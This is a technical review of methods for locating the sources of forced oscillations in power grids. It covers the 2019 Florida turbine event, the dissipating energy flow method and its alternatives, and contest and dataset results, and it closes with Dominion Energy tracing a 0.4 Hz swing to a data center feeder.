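Shortly before 4 a.m. Eastern time, the output of a steam turbine at a combined-cycle plant in Florida began to swing by about 200 MW peak to peak. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the swings to a bad connection in a voltage sensor. Using that sensor's readings, the turbine's controls calculated that the generator was putting out much less power than the steam was supplying. To keep the turbine from spinning too fast, they shut its intercept valves, which cut off the steam. Output fell, the apparent mismatch vanished, and the valves opened again. This cycle repeated about every four seconds.

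The resulting 0.25 Hz oscillation was close in frequency to a natural mode of the Eastern Interconnection, at 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, in which Florida's generators participate strongly. Power swings reached about 50 MW in New England, although the mode was well damped, at 12.9%. The oscillation also grew in parts of the grid while the plant's swing stayed the same size, and NERC could not explain why. At one 230-kilovolt bus, the voltage swing doubled from about 4 to 8 kilovolts.

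Operators in many control rooms noticed the oscillation but did not know where it came from. The hotline between reliability coordinators was out of order, so they called one another individually, and some passed on wrong information. Some operators took several generators off automatic control in case they were the cause, and others considered shutting down large units for safety. After 18 minutes the Florida plant's superintendent tripped the turbine because the staff could not regain control of it. The coordinators confirmed the source only hours later, and NERC found that most of their tools had been ineffective at locating it.

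ISO New England's service sent its email while the oscillation was still going on. Using only PMUs in New England, it correctly reported that the source was outside the area, in the direction of New York, so the operators knew that shutting down their own generators would not help. The direction alone could not show whether the source was in New York or beyond it, and in this case the energy was passing through New York from farther away.

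The location of the largest swing would have been a good clue to the source here for someone who could see the whole grid. The voltage angle swung by 9.3 degrees at an FNET/GridEye recorder in Miami, compared with 3.4 near Atlanta and about 2 in Virginia and New York. NERC credits these recorders and ordinary telemetry with quickly suggesting a possible source. But operators who see only their own territory will always find a largest swing somewhere in it, even when the source is a thousand miles away.

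At resonance, as in the Alberta case, comparing the size of swings across the whole grid may still not reveal the source. In one of the library's cases, a generator pulses at 0.86 Hz, close to a natural mode, and Maslennikov and Litvinov show a power swing elsewhere 2.75 times as large as the one at the source. Most events do not resonate, but an operator cannot easily tell which ones do. In *Detection the Source of Forced Oscillations*, Maslennikov (2017) therefore considers it too risky to rely on the largest swing for real-time decisions.

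The 2019 event led researchers at PNNL to apply DEF to the whole Eastern Interconnection. Their method divides the grid into regions and needs data only from the main lines between them, so utilities do not have to share detailed maps of their networks. Follum and colleagues first treated every region that sent out more energy than it received as a possible source, but small errors often made several regions qualify. They then tested two stricter rules. The first picks the region with the largest net outflow, and the second picks regions that send out energy on every line to a neighbor. Zhu and Farantatos later combined a simpler estimate of the energy flow, based on frequency and voltage angle, with two other methods. Their tool correctly placed the source in Florida using recordings of the 2019 event.

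### Why other parts of the grid can look like sources

DEF would always work if every part of the grid except the source were passive, meaning it could only absorb oscillation energy or pass it on. *Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method* (Chevalier, Vorobev and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple models of generators and loads are passive, and a 2019 paper extended the analysis to other equipment.

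| Part of the grid | Effect on oscillation energy |
|---|---|
| Generator with positive damping, simple model | absorbs it |
| Load that draws constant power | none |
| Load whose power rises with frequency | mostly absorbs it |
| Line or load with resistance | absorbs or adds it |
| Inverter that adjusts its voltage and frequency to its output | absorbs it if its resistance is small |
| Generator with a strong, fast voltage regulator | can add it |

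Resistance causes the most trouble because it can either add or absorb energy. The voltage at a bus has two components that both swing during an oscillation, and the direction of the effect depends on which one leads the other. In a simulation by Chevalier and colleagues, a resistive load on a bus with an oscillating voltage absorbed energy when one component led by a tenth of a cycle and added energy when it lagged by the same amount.

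The effect also appears in real data. A group of loads near Boston seemed to send out energy in each of 17 oscillations over about a month in 2018, though no more than about a tenth as much as the true source. Maslennikov concludes from more than 1,200 events that such errors do not seriously affect the results in New England. Tracing only the energy that generators send out avoids mistaking a load for the source, but it would miss a data center that was the source.

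Changing the energy formula cannot completely remove the problem. In *A Passivity Interpretation of Energy-Based Forced Oscillation Source Location Methods*, Chevalier, Vorobev and Turitsyn (2019) prove that no energy function of this type makes all the standard parts passive at once in a grid with resistance. Without resistance, DEF is fully reliable for a grid of simple generators and constant-power loads.

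They then deliberately made the method fail on the 39-bus model of New England. They first applied a 2 Hz oscillation at one generator, with constant-power loads and no line resistance, and the energy clearly led back to that generator. Next, they let the loads vary with voltage and frequency and raised the lines' average resistance to 15% of their reactance (their opposition to changes in current), up from the model's usual 6%. The lines now added so much energy that every generator, including the source, looked like a sink.

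An operator can check for this danger in advance. For a given bus and frequency, Chevalier and colleagues calculate two numbers from a model of the grid. If both are positive, the rest of the grid can only absorb energy from that bus, and DEF will find a source there. If either is negative, the result is unreliable. In the successful test the numbers were 0.007 and 2.11, and in the failed one they were −2.52 and 4.77. Tripling the strength of the voltage regulators and making them faster, without adding resistance, gave −0.1 and 1.53. The check requires no simulation, so a utility could run it for every large data center on its network, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the grid model.

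The way a source drives the oscillation also matters. In *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems*, Sun (2026) simulated a 0.379 Hz oscillation from one generator on a 243-bus model of the western grid. The oscillation entered through the governor, which controls the turbine's power, in one set of 12 simulations and through the exciter in another. Each simulation gave three stretches of data.

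| Method | Governor source | Exciter source |
|---|---|---|
| DEF | 36 of 36 correct | 0 of 36 correct |
| Complex DEF | 36 of 36 correct | 0 of 36 correct |
| Voltage and reactive power swing in step | 0 of 36 correct | 36 of 36 correct |

In both cases, comparing the measurements with a model of each possible source gave the right bus every time, so the data contained enough information to find the source. DEF lost that information when it reduced each line to one number. DEF does not always fail when the source is an exciter, as the 14 cases in the library show. The library includes measurements at every bus, while the western model includes them only at some, which may explain part of the difference.

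Sun also found a preventable mistake. On a small grid with four generators, the fourth was the source, but all four had negative DE values. The software had to name the generator with the highest value, so it picked the second, which was only the weakest sink. When every value is negative, a program should report that it has found no source.

A real event in Denmark exposed a similar weakness. *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark* (2025) ran ISO New England's software on PMU data from the Danish transmission grid. The software pointed to two locations that the investigation after the event had ruled out as the main sources. Energinet, the Danish grid operator, uses a method that looks for places where reactive power and voltage swing in step. This method identified a different location and worked well in this case. It is less reliable for natural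 oscillations, where the result depends heavily on which stretch of data the analyst chooses.

### Complex DEF

Complex DEF tries to correct for resistance. It starts from the same energy in another form, with the oscillating current Δ*I* and voltage Δ*V* written as complex numbers:

$$W_c = \int \Delta I^{*}\,d(\Delta V), \qquad s = \frac{\operatorname{Im}W_c + K\operatorname{Re}W_c}{\sqrt{1+K^2}}$$

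The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and *s* is the line's score. Ordinary DEF uses only the imaginary part, so *K* is zero. Complex DEF also adds some of the real part. For the western test model, Sun uses a *K* of 0.135, following earlier work.

This can help because the energy that a line adds or absorbs over a full cycle is proportional to *R* − *KX*, where *R* is the line's resistance and *X* is its reactance. In ordinary DEF, *K* is zero, so the whole resistance counts. If *K* equals *R*/*X*, the two terms cancel and the line has no effect on the result. A *K* of 0.135 therefore suits lines whose resistance is 13.5% of their reactance.

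The correction is exact only if every part of the grid has the same ratio of resistance to reactance. This ratio is much lower in large transformers than in most lines, so a *K* that suits the lines introduces an error at the transformers. This is consistent with the proof by Chevalier and colleagues that no formula of this kind works for everything.

*Complex Dissipating Energy Flow Method for Forced Oscillation Source Location* (Gill Estevez, Marchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method performs well in simulated cases where ordinary DEF fails. In the exciter cases in Sun's test, complex DEF raised the true source bus from a median rank of about 66 to sixth, but both methods ranked another bus first. Complex DEF would therefore have given an operator a much better list of suspects, but an operator who checked only the top-ranked bus would have gone to the wrong place with either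 method.

### What matters for data centers

Krajacic and colleagues do not try to locate the source of an oscillation, since the locations of large AI data centers are already known. But those locations do not show which data center is driving a particular oscillation, or whether a power plant is driving it instead.

DEF should work fairly well for the slow cycle of a training run. The electronic converters that feed the servers are close to constant-power loads, meaning that their power stays nearly constant when the grid's voltage changes. Such loads neither add nor absorb oscillation energy in response to the grid, so the energy flow DEF measures at the site comes mostly from the pulsing of the computers. That pulsing is mainly in active power, like the governor source that DEF found 36 times out of 36. DEF's expected performance here is an inference from tests on generators, and cooling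 equipment or backup power systems at a site could respond differently.

The irregular timing of training is a smaller concern. Gill Estevez, Marchi and Galarza (2020) point out that most methods assume a steady frequency, although the frequency of a real oscillation in New England in October 2017 drifted. The software's filter for a 0.4 Hz oscillation passes oscillations from iterations lasting about 2.3 to 2.8 seconds, so ordinary variation would stay within that range. Changing the batch size during a recording could move the oscillation outside it.

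Missing measurements are a bigger problem. *Practical Use of Synchrophasor Technology in New England* (Luo, Maslennikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that, since December 2017, ISO New England has required PMUs where generators of 100 MVA or more connect to the grid. The rule doesn't cover loads. Without a PMU at the data center, the software could trace the energy only to the nearest measured lines, which might serve several customers.

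DEF can also give misleading results when two clusters pulse at the same frequency. Suppose a second cluster at bus 3 of the example grid swings by half as much as the first and runs half a cycle late. The first cluster determines the timing of the frequency swing, so the second draws extra power when the frequency is high and less when it is low. This helps damp the oscillation and makes the second cluster's DE coefficient negative, so DEF would classify it as a sink even though it is pulsing too. A negative coefficient at a data center therefore does not rule out training there. The size of the power swing at the data center's point of interconnection is a better test.

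DEF is least dependable for fast oscillations caused by the converters' own controls, such as the 23 Hz event in Texas. PMUs record them poorly, and Maslennikov warns that strong controls at many converters can also distort the energy flow. The proposed remedy is to calculate the energy from voltage and current waveforms instead of phasors, using synchronized data with at least 200 samples per second. The calculation would have to include both of the oscillation's sidebands. *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow* (2025) extends the method to trace how converter controls disturb one another at frequencies below and above the grid frequency.

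## Other ways to find the source, and how often they are right

Dissipating energy flow (DEF) needs voltage and current measurements near the source, and it can fail when a generator's exciter or an electronic converter drives the oscillation. *A Survey of Oscillation Localization Techniques in Power Systems* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that need a model of the grid from methods that use only measurements. A model can reveal why an oscillation occurs, but an inaccurate one can cause large errors. Measurement-based methods adapt more easily to a changing network, although some need a lot of computing power.

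### The largest swing and the leading phase

The simplest method is to look for the place with the largest swing, but resonance can put that place far from the source. In 2021, the engineering society IEEE and NASPI held a contest for source-location methods with 13 hard simulated cases. The largest power swing was away from the source in 9 of them (Wang and Maslennikov, 2021, *IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest*).

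Mode-shape methods also compare when each place reaches its peak. In the version that Zhu and Farantatos developed at EPRI, oscillation energy flows from places that swing earlier to places that swing later, so the place that swings first is the suspected source. The method needs only one kind of measurement, such as frequency, and no map of the network.

Comparing phase angles to see which bus leads is less reliable when two regions swing in nearly opposite directions. In the three-bus example, bus 2 leads bus 1 by 169 degrees. If the measured difference were 12 degrees larger, bus 1 would seem to lead instead. Huang, Freris and colleagues (2020) add in *A Synchrophasor Data-driven Method for Forced Oscillation Localization under Resonance Conditions* that the theory behind such phase patterns assumes simple generators, and that nobody has established whether it holds for complex ones.

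### Cross-power spectral density

Cross-power spectral density (CPSD) compares the timing of power with the timing of voltage at the same end of a line. Osipov, Konstantinopoulos and Chow (2021), in *Cross Power Spectral Density based Approach for Locating Oscillations in Power Systems*, start from the power that flows from bus 1 to bus 2 on a line without resistance:

$$P \approx \frac{V_1V_2}{X}(\theta_1-\theta_2), \qquad Q \approx \frac{V_1(V_1-V_2)}{X}$$

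*V* and θ are the size and angle of the voltage at each bus, *X* is the line's reactance, and *P* and *Q* are the active and reactive power. The method treats the voltage at bus 1 as an input and the power as an output. The source is on bus 1's side if the power swing leads the voltage swing, and on bus 2's side if it lags.

The cross spectrum measures this lead or lag at the oscillation's frequency:

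$$S_{\theta P} = \hat\theta_1^{*}\,\hat P, \qquad \operatorname{Im}S_{\theta P} = A_\theta A_P\sin(\varphi_P-\varphi_\theta)$$

The hats mark Fourier transforms, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. Each pair *A* and φ gives the amplitude and phase of one signal, up to a constant factor. A positive imaginary part means power leads.

In the three-bus example, the voltage angle at bus 3 swings by 0.081 radians and the cluster's power leads it by 90 degrees, so the imaginary part is 64 × 0.081 = 5.2. At bus 2, the power toward bus 1 leads by only 5.6 degrees, which gives 2.5. At bus 1, the power toward bus 2 lags by 5.7 degrees, which gives −2.5. Bus 3 has the largest value, so the method correctly identifies the cluster as the source.

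These values are the DEF results divided by π times the oscillation frequency. The two methods agree exactly in this case because the frequency swing is always a quarter of a cycle ahead of the angle swing. CPSD also compares voltage magnitude with reactive power and with active power. According to Osipov and colleagues, CPSD performs well when the power drawn by loads depends on voltage, and when the oscillation is very slow.

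The full procedure has five steps:

1. Convert the voltage angles to radians, remove the jumps that occur when an angle passes 180 degrees, and subtract the angle at a reference bus. This removes the drift that occurs when the grid is not at exactly 60 Hz. The reference should hardly oscillate, since the subtraction adds its swing to every other signal.
2. Split each signal into faster and slower components, and subtract the slowest, which represents the steady state. This replaces DEF's narrow filter.
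3. Calculate the cross spectra for every measured line.
4. Choose the line with the largest positive imaginary part. In a meshed network, add up the values for all the lines leaving each bus and choose the bus with the largest total.
5. Compare the swings in active and reactive power. A larger active swing suggests a governor, a cyclic load or the sending end of a high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) line. Otherwise, the likely source is an exciter or the line's receiving end.

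A training cluster swings mainly in active power, so the last step would group it with a faulty governor, and the analyst would have to check what is connected at that bus. Dominion Energy's engineers have used the method on a data center, where the mode shape could not show whether the load was a source or a sink (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long Term*).

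CPSD needs a long recording to separate nearby frequencies, which causes problems if the oscillation changes during the recording. In *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources*, Cai, Pierrou and colleagues (2025) simulated a solar plant whose forcing switched every five seconds among 0.379, 0.614 and 1.27 Hz. The three peaks they picked from the spectrum were at 0.525, 0.675 and 0.725 Hz, where there was no forcing. CPSD missed the source at those frequencies but found it at 1.27 Hz. A site that switches between training jobs during a recording could cause the same mistake, so an analyst should first check how the spectrum changes over time.

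### Locating a source without power measurements

EPRI's dissipating-potential method estimates energy flow from voltage angles and frequency alone. The power on a line depends mainly on the angle difference between its ends, so that difference can take the place of measured power:

$$DE_{ij} \approx \sum(\Delta\theta_i-\Delta\theta_j)\,\Delta f_i, \qquad U_i-U_j \approx DE_{ij}$$

The sum runs over the readings in the recording. *DE_ij* is the estimated energy flow between PMUs *i* and *j*, and *U* is a potential that the software assigns to each place so that energy flows from high to low. The place with the highest potential is the suspected source. In the three-bus example, the potential falls from bus 3 to bus 2 to bus 1, regardless of the line reactances. On a real network, ignoring the reactances makes the estimates rougher, but the analyst then needs no map of the lines.

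EPRI's tool combines this result with the mode-angle method and the largest swing, giving the largest swing less weight. It found the source in 15 of 18 simulated cases, including three with rectangular forcing at an exciter and one at a governor. The three cases it failed all had two sources, which the tool cannot handle.

Zhu and Farantatos also ran the tool on the 13 contest cases without current measurements. It identified a source or a nearby bus in 12 cases and the wrong area in the other. In each of the two cases that had two sources, it found only one. In the case where a load was the source, it identified a nearby bus but could not determine what kind of equipment was there.

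An observer without access to substations could estimate which region a slow oscillation comes from by using the voltage angles that FNET/GridEye's recorders already measure at ordinary outlets. Transformers between the transmission grid and an outlet shift the angle by a nearly constant amount, which disappears when the software subtracts the average. But the estimate can be no finer than the spacing of the recorders, and showing that a particular data center is the source would still require measuring the current flowing into it.

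### Inferred impulse responses

An impulse response describes how a brief push at one place moves the rest of the grid. An analyst who knows the response to a push at every possible source can locate an oscillation's source by finding the response that best matches the oscillation. *Data-driven Forced Oscillation Localization using Inferred Impulse Responses* (Liu, Zhu and Kekatos, 2023) shows how to estimate these responses without a grid model.

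This method uses the small random swings that occur in ordinary operation. If a particular pattern elsewhere tends to follow a rise in frequency at generator A, a push at A should produce a similar pattern. The software measures this relationship with cross-correlation, which compares one signal with delayed copies of another. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 10 minutes of ordinary data, filtered to 0.1–0.8 Hz, and 20 seconds of data from the oscillation.

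The software finds the oscillation's frequency ξ from its largest spectral peak. For each candidate source *l*, it then calculates

$$E_l = \min_u\left\|\hat C_l(\xi)\,u-\hat x(\xi)\right\|^2$$

Here *x̂* contains the size and phase of the measured oscillation at every sensor, and *Ĉ_l* is the pattern predicted from the ordinary data for a push at *l*. The unknown complex number *u* represents the size and timing of the push. The candidate with the smallest error *E_l* is the suspected source.

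This version needs the generators' rotor speeds, which PMUs do not measure directly. When the software uses frequency readings from nearby buses instead, it matches only the phases, because the predicted sizes are less reliable. The theory also assumes that the lines have no resistance, that every generator has the same ratio of damping to inertia, and that random disturbances are larger where inertia is larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption may not be very realistic.

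They tested the method on a 68-bus grid with 16 generators, using forcing at four natural frequencies.

| Source and measurements | Named the exact source | Named the source or a neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, rotor speed of every generator | 98.4% | 100% |
| Governor, frequency at every generator bus | 92.2% | 96.9% |
| Governor, frequency at nearby buses only | 87.5% | 98.5% |
| Exciter, frequency at every generator bus | 30.6% | 97.2% |
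| Exciter, frequency at nearby buses only | 36.1% | 94.5% |

When two generators pulsed at different frequencies and only nearby buses had sensors, the method identified both generators exactly in 44% of the tests. In two of the hardest contest cases, resonance spread the oscillation and the source had no PMU. The method still picked the monitored bus closest to the source in both cases, using data from only nine generators and 15 seconds of the oscillation before the grid fault.

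The tests did not include pulsing loads. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could cover them but expect the controls of loads and batteries to act too fast to resonate with inter-area modes. That reasoning does not apply to AI training, where the computing itself makes power use rise and fall slowly. To trace an oscillation to a load, an analyst would need a sensor near each candidate data center and would have to test whether the inferred responses are accurate there.

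If a long training run already has the cluster pulsing when the analyst collects reference data on ordinary conditions, the correlations at that frequency mostly reflect the cluster's oscillation. Each candidate's predicted pattern then has the same shape as the oscillation being traced, so all the candidates fit about equally well. The reference data should come from before the run began or from a long pause in it.

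### Separating the source from the common pattern

During a resonance, most of the grid swings in a common pattern. Huang and colleagues look for the few measurements that depart from it. They put the data in a table *Y*, with one row for each measurement and one column for each moment, and split it into a common part *L* and a part *S* that consists mostly of zeros:

$$\min_S\ \|Y-S\|_*+\xi\|S\|_1, \qquad L=Y-S$$

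The first term is small when a few patterns explain most of *L*, and the second is small when *S* has few large entries. ξ sets the balance between the two terms. The source should be near the measurement with the largest entry in *S*. On the 68-bus grid, this method correctly identified the bus next to the pulsing generator, even though the largest swing was elsewhere.

Robust principal component analysis needs no grid model or map, but the link between the physics and the mostly empty table it produces is less certain than the energy argument behind DEF. *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* describes sparse identification (SINDy), which seems more accurate when a governor is the source. This matters for data centers because, like governors, they mainly affect active power.

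SINDy fits an equation for how each generator's angle and speed change. The equation includes the ordinary interaction with other generators, plus a sine and a cosine at the oscillation's frequency. The generator whose data require the largest sine and cosine terms is the suspected source. The method located the sources in most of 24 test cases, six of them real events in New England, and failed in two. If the source has no sensor, the method may still point to the closest generator. The basic version has no equation for a load, so it would have to be extended to locate a data center.

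### Machine learning

General Electric's entry in the 2021 contest combined a neural network with DEF. The team simulated more than 20,000 oscillations, varying the location, frequency, size, noise level and type of load (Zheng, 2021, *GE's Solution*). For each one, it calculated the DEF values on the monitored lines and trained the network to identify the source bus from them. The network could then recognize a source's pattern of energy flows even when the source's own line had no sensor.

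Only 58 of the grid's 243 buses and 23 of its 56 power plants had PMUs in the contest data. In one case, the current from the source plant was unmeasured, but the network still gave the correct bus a score of 0.95 and the next candidate 0.04. The team checked suspected generators by feeding recorded voltages into models of them. If a model's power output did not match the measurements, the generator might have a fault.

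This approach requires an accurate grid model, and the simulations must include the kind of source the analyst is looking for. A neural network trained only on generator faults could wrongly trace a data center's oscillation to the nearest power plant. Cai and colleagues note that engineers must also retrain machine-learning methods before using them on a new grid.

### The 2021 contest

The contest compared four groups of methods on the same data: energy-based methods; methods based on the size and shape of the swing; machine learning and grid models; and CPSD. Sixty teams signed up and 21 submitted answers. The organizers simulated oscillations on a 240-bus model of the western grid. They gave the teams a similar grid model and PMU data that had noise and missing readings and didn't cover every plant (Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos (2021), in *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location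 Contest*). According to Zheng, teams earned points for naming the area, bus, equipment and controller, with partial credit for a bus next to the source, but they got no points for a case if they named the wrong area.

The Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute team, which used CPSD, and the General Electric team tied for first with 110 points, close to a perfect score. The third team scored 99, the fourth 82 and the last 17. Follum and colleagues concluded that energy-based methods worked best, and that machine learning and grid models were less effective on their own but useful supplements. ISO New England's *ISO-NE continues to gain international recognition for innovative Oscillation Source Location Technology* reports that eight of the top nine teams used its energy-flow method.

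ISO New England helped run the contest, so its view of the results is not independent. But the organizers had searched more than 1,000 simulations for cases in which DEF or the largest-swing method would fail, so the contest probably didn't favor DEF. The wide range of scores also shows that success depends heavily on how a team applies a method. The results are therefore better evidence of what skilled analysts can do than of how well software performs when it runs automatically.

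In the tenth case, one generator pulsed at 0.614 Hz and another at 1.218 Hz. The Rensselaer team assumed the higher frequency was a harmonic of the lower one and did not look for a second source, while the General Electric team overlooked the second oscillation. The true second harmonic would have been at 1.228 Hz, and separating frequencies 0.01 Hz apart takes about 100 seconds of steady data. The same mistake is possible with AI training loads, so an analyst who sees what look like a training load's harmonics should check their exact frequencies and locate the source of each one separately.

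One case had a load as its source and another used rectangular forcing. General Electric's team answered both correctly, but no case was designed to combine a load source with rectangular forcing. An unscored fourteenth case tested the effect of PMU filters. Eleven of 13 submissions gave the same answers with P-class and M-class PMUs, which suggests that the choice of filter matters little for slow oscillations.

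### The Washington State University library

Contest cases are few and deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often a method would be right across a wide range of conditions. *Datasets for Power System Forced Oscillation Responses (DPSYFOR)* (Joshi and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes 27,000 simulated cases created to help measure this. The simulations use the 240-bus model and a 15,000-bus model of the western grid. Each case lasts four minutes, with forcing between 0.1 and 1.5 Hz at a governor or an exciter during the second half.

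The test compared DEF with the largest-swing method on the smaller model. Each method had to identify one generator as the source. The ranges below cover different versions of the test.

| Forcing | Largest swing, governor | DEF, governor | Largest swing, exciter | DEF, exciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33–42% | 98–99.8% | 2–4% | 39–41% |
| 5% | 68% | 99.7–100% | 23% | 58–59% |
| 10% | 67–75% | 98–100% | 39–41% | 59–62% |

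Stronger forcing improved the largest-swing method but never made it reliable. DEF almost always found the source when it was in a governor, but it identified the wrong generator in 38 to 61% of the exciter cases. It still did better than in Sun's exciter tests, where it found none of the sources, so its success depends on the grid and the choice of cases. Joshi and Venkatasubramanian conclude that engineers still lack a method that works in all cases.

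The governor results are the better guide for a training cluster, although the library contains no pulsing loads. The tests also included power measurements at the generator buses, but an analyst may have none at a data center.

### Converters and apparent load swings

Solar plants, wind farms and HVDC lines connect to the grid through converters, whose controls respond differently from a generator's rotor. Cai and colleagues compared three methods on these converter-connected sources in the 240-bus model. The table shows the number of tests in which each method identified the exact bus.

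| Source | DEF | CPSD | SINDy with converter equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar or wind plant, 27 tests | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| HVDC line, 9 tests | 4 | 8 | 5 |

SINDy identified the HVDC line every time but confused its two ends in four tests. The solar and wind tests more closely resemble an AI training load because the forcing acted on the active power that a converter exchanges with the grid. All three methods did well in those tests, although Cai and colleagues developed the best-performing method themselves.

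DEF misclassified the source in the Danish event, a real converter fault in which a 145 MW solar park with faulty control settings caused a 0.16 Hz oscillation. *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark* shows that the park's energy flow was the largest in magnitude of any measured site but negative, so DEF classified the park as the largest sink. Energinet narrowed the search to three sites by checking reactive power and voltage. Engineers then identified the park using practical information, such as which new plants were being tested.

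Extended dynamic mode decomposition found the source from PMU data alone in one blind test. The method fits a set of equations to the measurements, extracts the oscillating pattern and ranks sites by how strongly they participate in it. This single success is encouraging, but a site can participate strongly in an oscillation without causing it.

An analyst can also mistake a measurement error for a pulsing load. In one contest case, Zheng's team calculated the power of an unmonitored load from the voltages and flows around it. The load seemed to swing by 200 to 300 MW, although the true source was a generator elsewhere. Voltage angles that should have agreed differed by as much as 0.1 degree, possibly because the data came from a mix of P-class and M-class PMUs. On a line with low reactance, a small angle error produces a large error in the calculated power. Before blaming a data center for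 a calculated swing, an analyst should measure its current directly.

### Locating sub-synchronous oscillations

Fast oscillations require different data because PMUs can distort their phase as well as their size, and a phase error can reverse the apparent direction of energy flow. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra et al., 2025) describes one in a part of Dominion's grid with many data centers. It lasted two hours and disappeared before operators could act.

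With voltage and current waveforms, an analyst can examine each sideband of the oscillation separately. One family of methods calculates the resistance that a device presents at the sideband's frequency:

$$R_s = \operatorname{Re}\left(\frac{V_s}{I_s}\right)$$

*V_s* is the sideband voltage at the device's terminals, and *I_s* is the sideband current flowing into it. An ordinary resistance absorbs energy, while a negative resistance means the device feeds energy into the oscillation and is a likely source. A load that pulses independently can also have a negative resistance, because its current creates the voltage swing across the rest of the grid. Another family of methods calculates the power at the sideband frequencies. Energy-based methods extend DEF to waveforms.

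*Synthetic Point-on-Wave Dataset for Benchmarking Subsynchronous Oscillation Source Localization Techniques* (Gill Estevez, Maslennikov and Wang), released in 2026, provides 11 simulated cases for testing these methods on a 14-bus, 50 Hz grid. Each case has 60 seconds of voltages and currents at every bus, sampled 500 times a second. In five cases, badly tuned converters or their interaction with generators cause natural oscillations of 1.47 to 22.15 Hz. In the other six, a 7 Hz signal drives the active or reactive power of one converter at a time.

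In one case, two converters together sustain a natural 19.2 Hz oscillation while a third helps damp it, so identifying a single source may not be enough. In another case, an 8.6 Hz oscillation has sidebands at 41.4 and 58.6 Hz, and the upper one is stronger. Gill Estevez and colleagues warn that which sideband is stronger can differ between grids, so examining only the lower one could miss much of the oscillation.

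The benchmark cases do not include scores for competing methods, and none contains a data center. Engineers therefore have much less evidence about how often they can correctly locate the source of fast oscillations than they have for the slow swings of AI training.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the oscillation's frequency, the grid's natural modes, the available sensors and the suspected type of source. For the slow oscillations in the table, the analyst should use at least two methods if the data allow it.

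| Frequency | Near a natural mode? | Sensors | Suspected source | First method to try | Likely precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2 Hz | No | Voltage and current at each site | Any | Largest power swing | One site |
| 0.1–2 Hz | Yes or unknown | Voltage and current at each site | Training load or governor | CPSD or DEF | One site |
| 0.1–2 Hz | Yes or unknown | Voltage and current at each site | Exciter | Comparison with a grid model | One bus if the model is accurate |
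| 0.1–0.8 Hz | Yes | PMUs near the source, with earlier data free of the oscillation | Generator; loads untested | Inferred impulse responses | A bus and its neighbors |
| 0.1–2 Hz | Either | Few PMUs, but an accurate grid model | Any type included in the simulations | Neural network, checked with simulations | One bus or a short list |
| 0.1–2 Hz | Either | Voltage, angle and frequency only | A single source of any type | Dissipating potential | A region or nearby bus |
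| 0.1–2 Hz | Either | Voltage and current at each site | Solar, wind or HVDC converter | CPSD and SINDy together | One site, or one HVDC line |
| 5–59 Hz | Either | Synchronized voltage and current waveforms | Converter or data center | Sideband resistance or waveform-based DEF | Possibly one device; accuracy unknown |

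## A data center traced in practice: Dominion Energy's 0.4 Hz case

Most tests of methods for locating an oscillation's source use simulations or faulty generators. But engineers at Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia, traced a slow oscillation to a working data center. In July 2025, a line went out of service in an area with many data centers, and operators noticed power on a nearby 230-kilovolt line swinging by 10 to 15 MW. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues explain how they found the source and why the outage was not the cause.

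The area has no power plants and normally gets its power over two paths, one through substation P and the other over a line between substations C and D. When the line at P went out, line C–D had to carry all the area's power, including the supply to a data center rated at 100 MW at substation H. An alarm for loading at 90% of the line's thermal limit kept switching on and off because the control room's slow telemetry recorded only some of the oscillation's peaks.

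Operators linked the swings to the outage. With only one supply path, the area was electrically weaker, and Dominion had already seen a 14.7 Hz oscillation from data center equipment on a weak part of its grid. If the controls at the site had become unstable again, the swings could have grown. If the load was rising and falling as it normally did, the main concern was whether the line and nearby generators could withstand the swings.

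### From the line to one feeder

Fault recorders at four substations sampled the voltage and current 4,800 times a second and produced synchrophasor data at 60 frames per second. The engineers reduced this to 30 frames per second, which is ample for tracking a 0.4 Hz oscillation.

They first compared the spectrum of active power on line C–D before and after the outage and found new peaks afterward at 0.40 Hz and its harmonics. The harmonics made a natural inter-area mode unlikely, but they did not rule out unstable controls, which can also produce a repeating swing with harmonics.

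Next, the engineers compared active and reactive power over 10 minutes of the outage. Oscillations on Dominion's grid often involve voltage and reactive power, but this one was mostly in active power, as an oscillation from a computing load would be. So the engineers used active power to look for the source.

Mode shapes, which compare the size and timing of the swing on each line, indicated that the oscillation came from one of the data center's two feeders, labeled Load 2. Load 2 swung strongly at 0.40 Hz and at the second and third harmonics. Load 1 did not, although the two feeders usually split the data center's demand equally. Earlier measurements of current showed that demand had temporarily moved from Load 1 to Load 2 in July, which explained the difference. Without those measurements, an analyst might have concluded that half the site was running something different.

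The mode shapes could not show whether Load 2 was driving the swing or responding to it. In a radial network, where power has only one way in, the same swing passes through every line between the load and the rest of the grid. The swing was about as strong on Line C–S, which supplies the area, as at Load 2.

To settle the question, the engineers used cross-spectral density, which compares the timing of two signals at a chosen frequency. They treated active power as the cause and voltage as the effect, because the converters at a data center control the current they draw. A standard approximation for the voltage at a load shows why the timing is informative:

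$$\Delta V \approx \frac{R\,\Delta P + X\,\Delta Q}{V}$$

Δ*P* and Δ*Q* are the changes in active and reactive power sent into the grid, and *R* and *X* are the resistance and reactance between the load and the strong part of the grid. When a data center draws less power, Δ*P* is positive and the voltage rises. A resistive load that is only responding to a voltage swing draws more power as the voltage rises, so its Δ*P* is negative.

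At Load 2, the cross-spectral density was large and its angle was between 0 and 90 degrees at both 0.40 Hz and the second harmonic. Mishra and colleagues took this as proof that Load 2 was the source. They gave more weight to the size of the voltage than to its angle, because errors in the recorders' clocks distort the angle.

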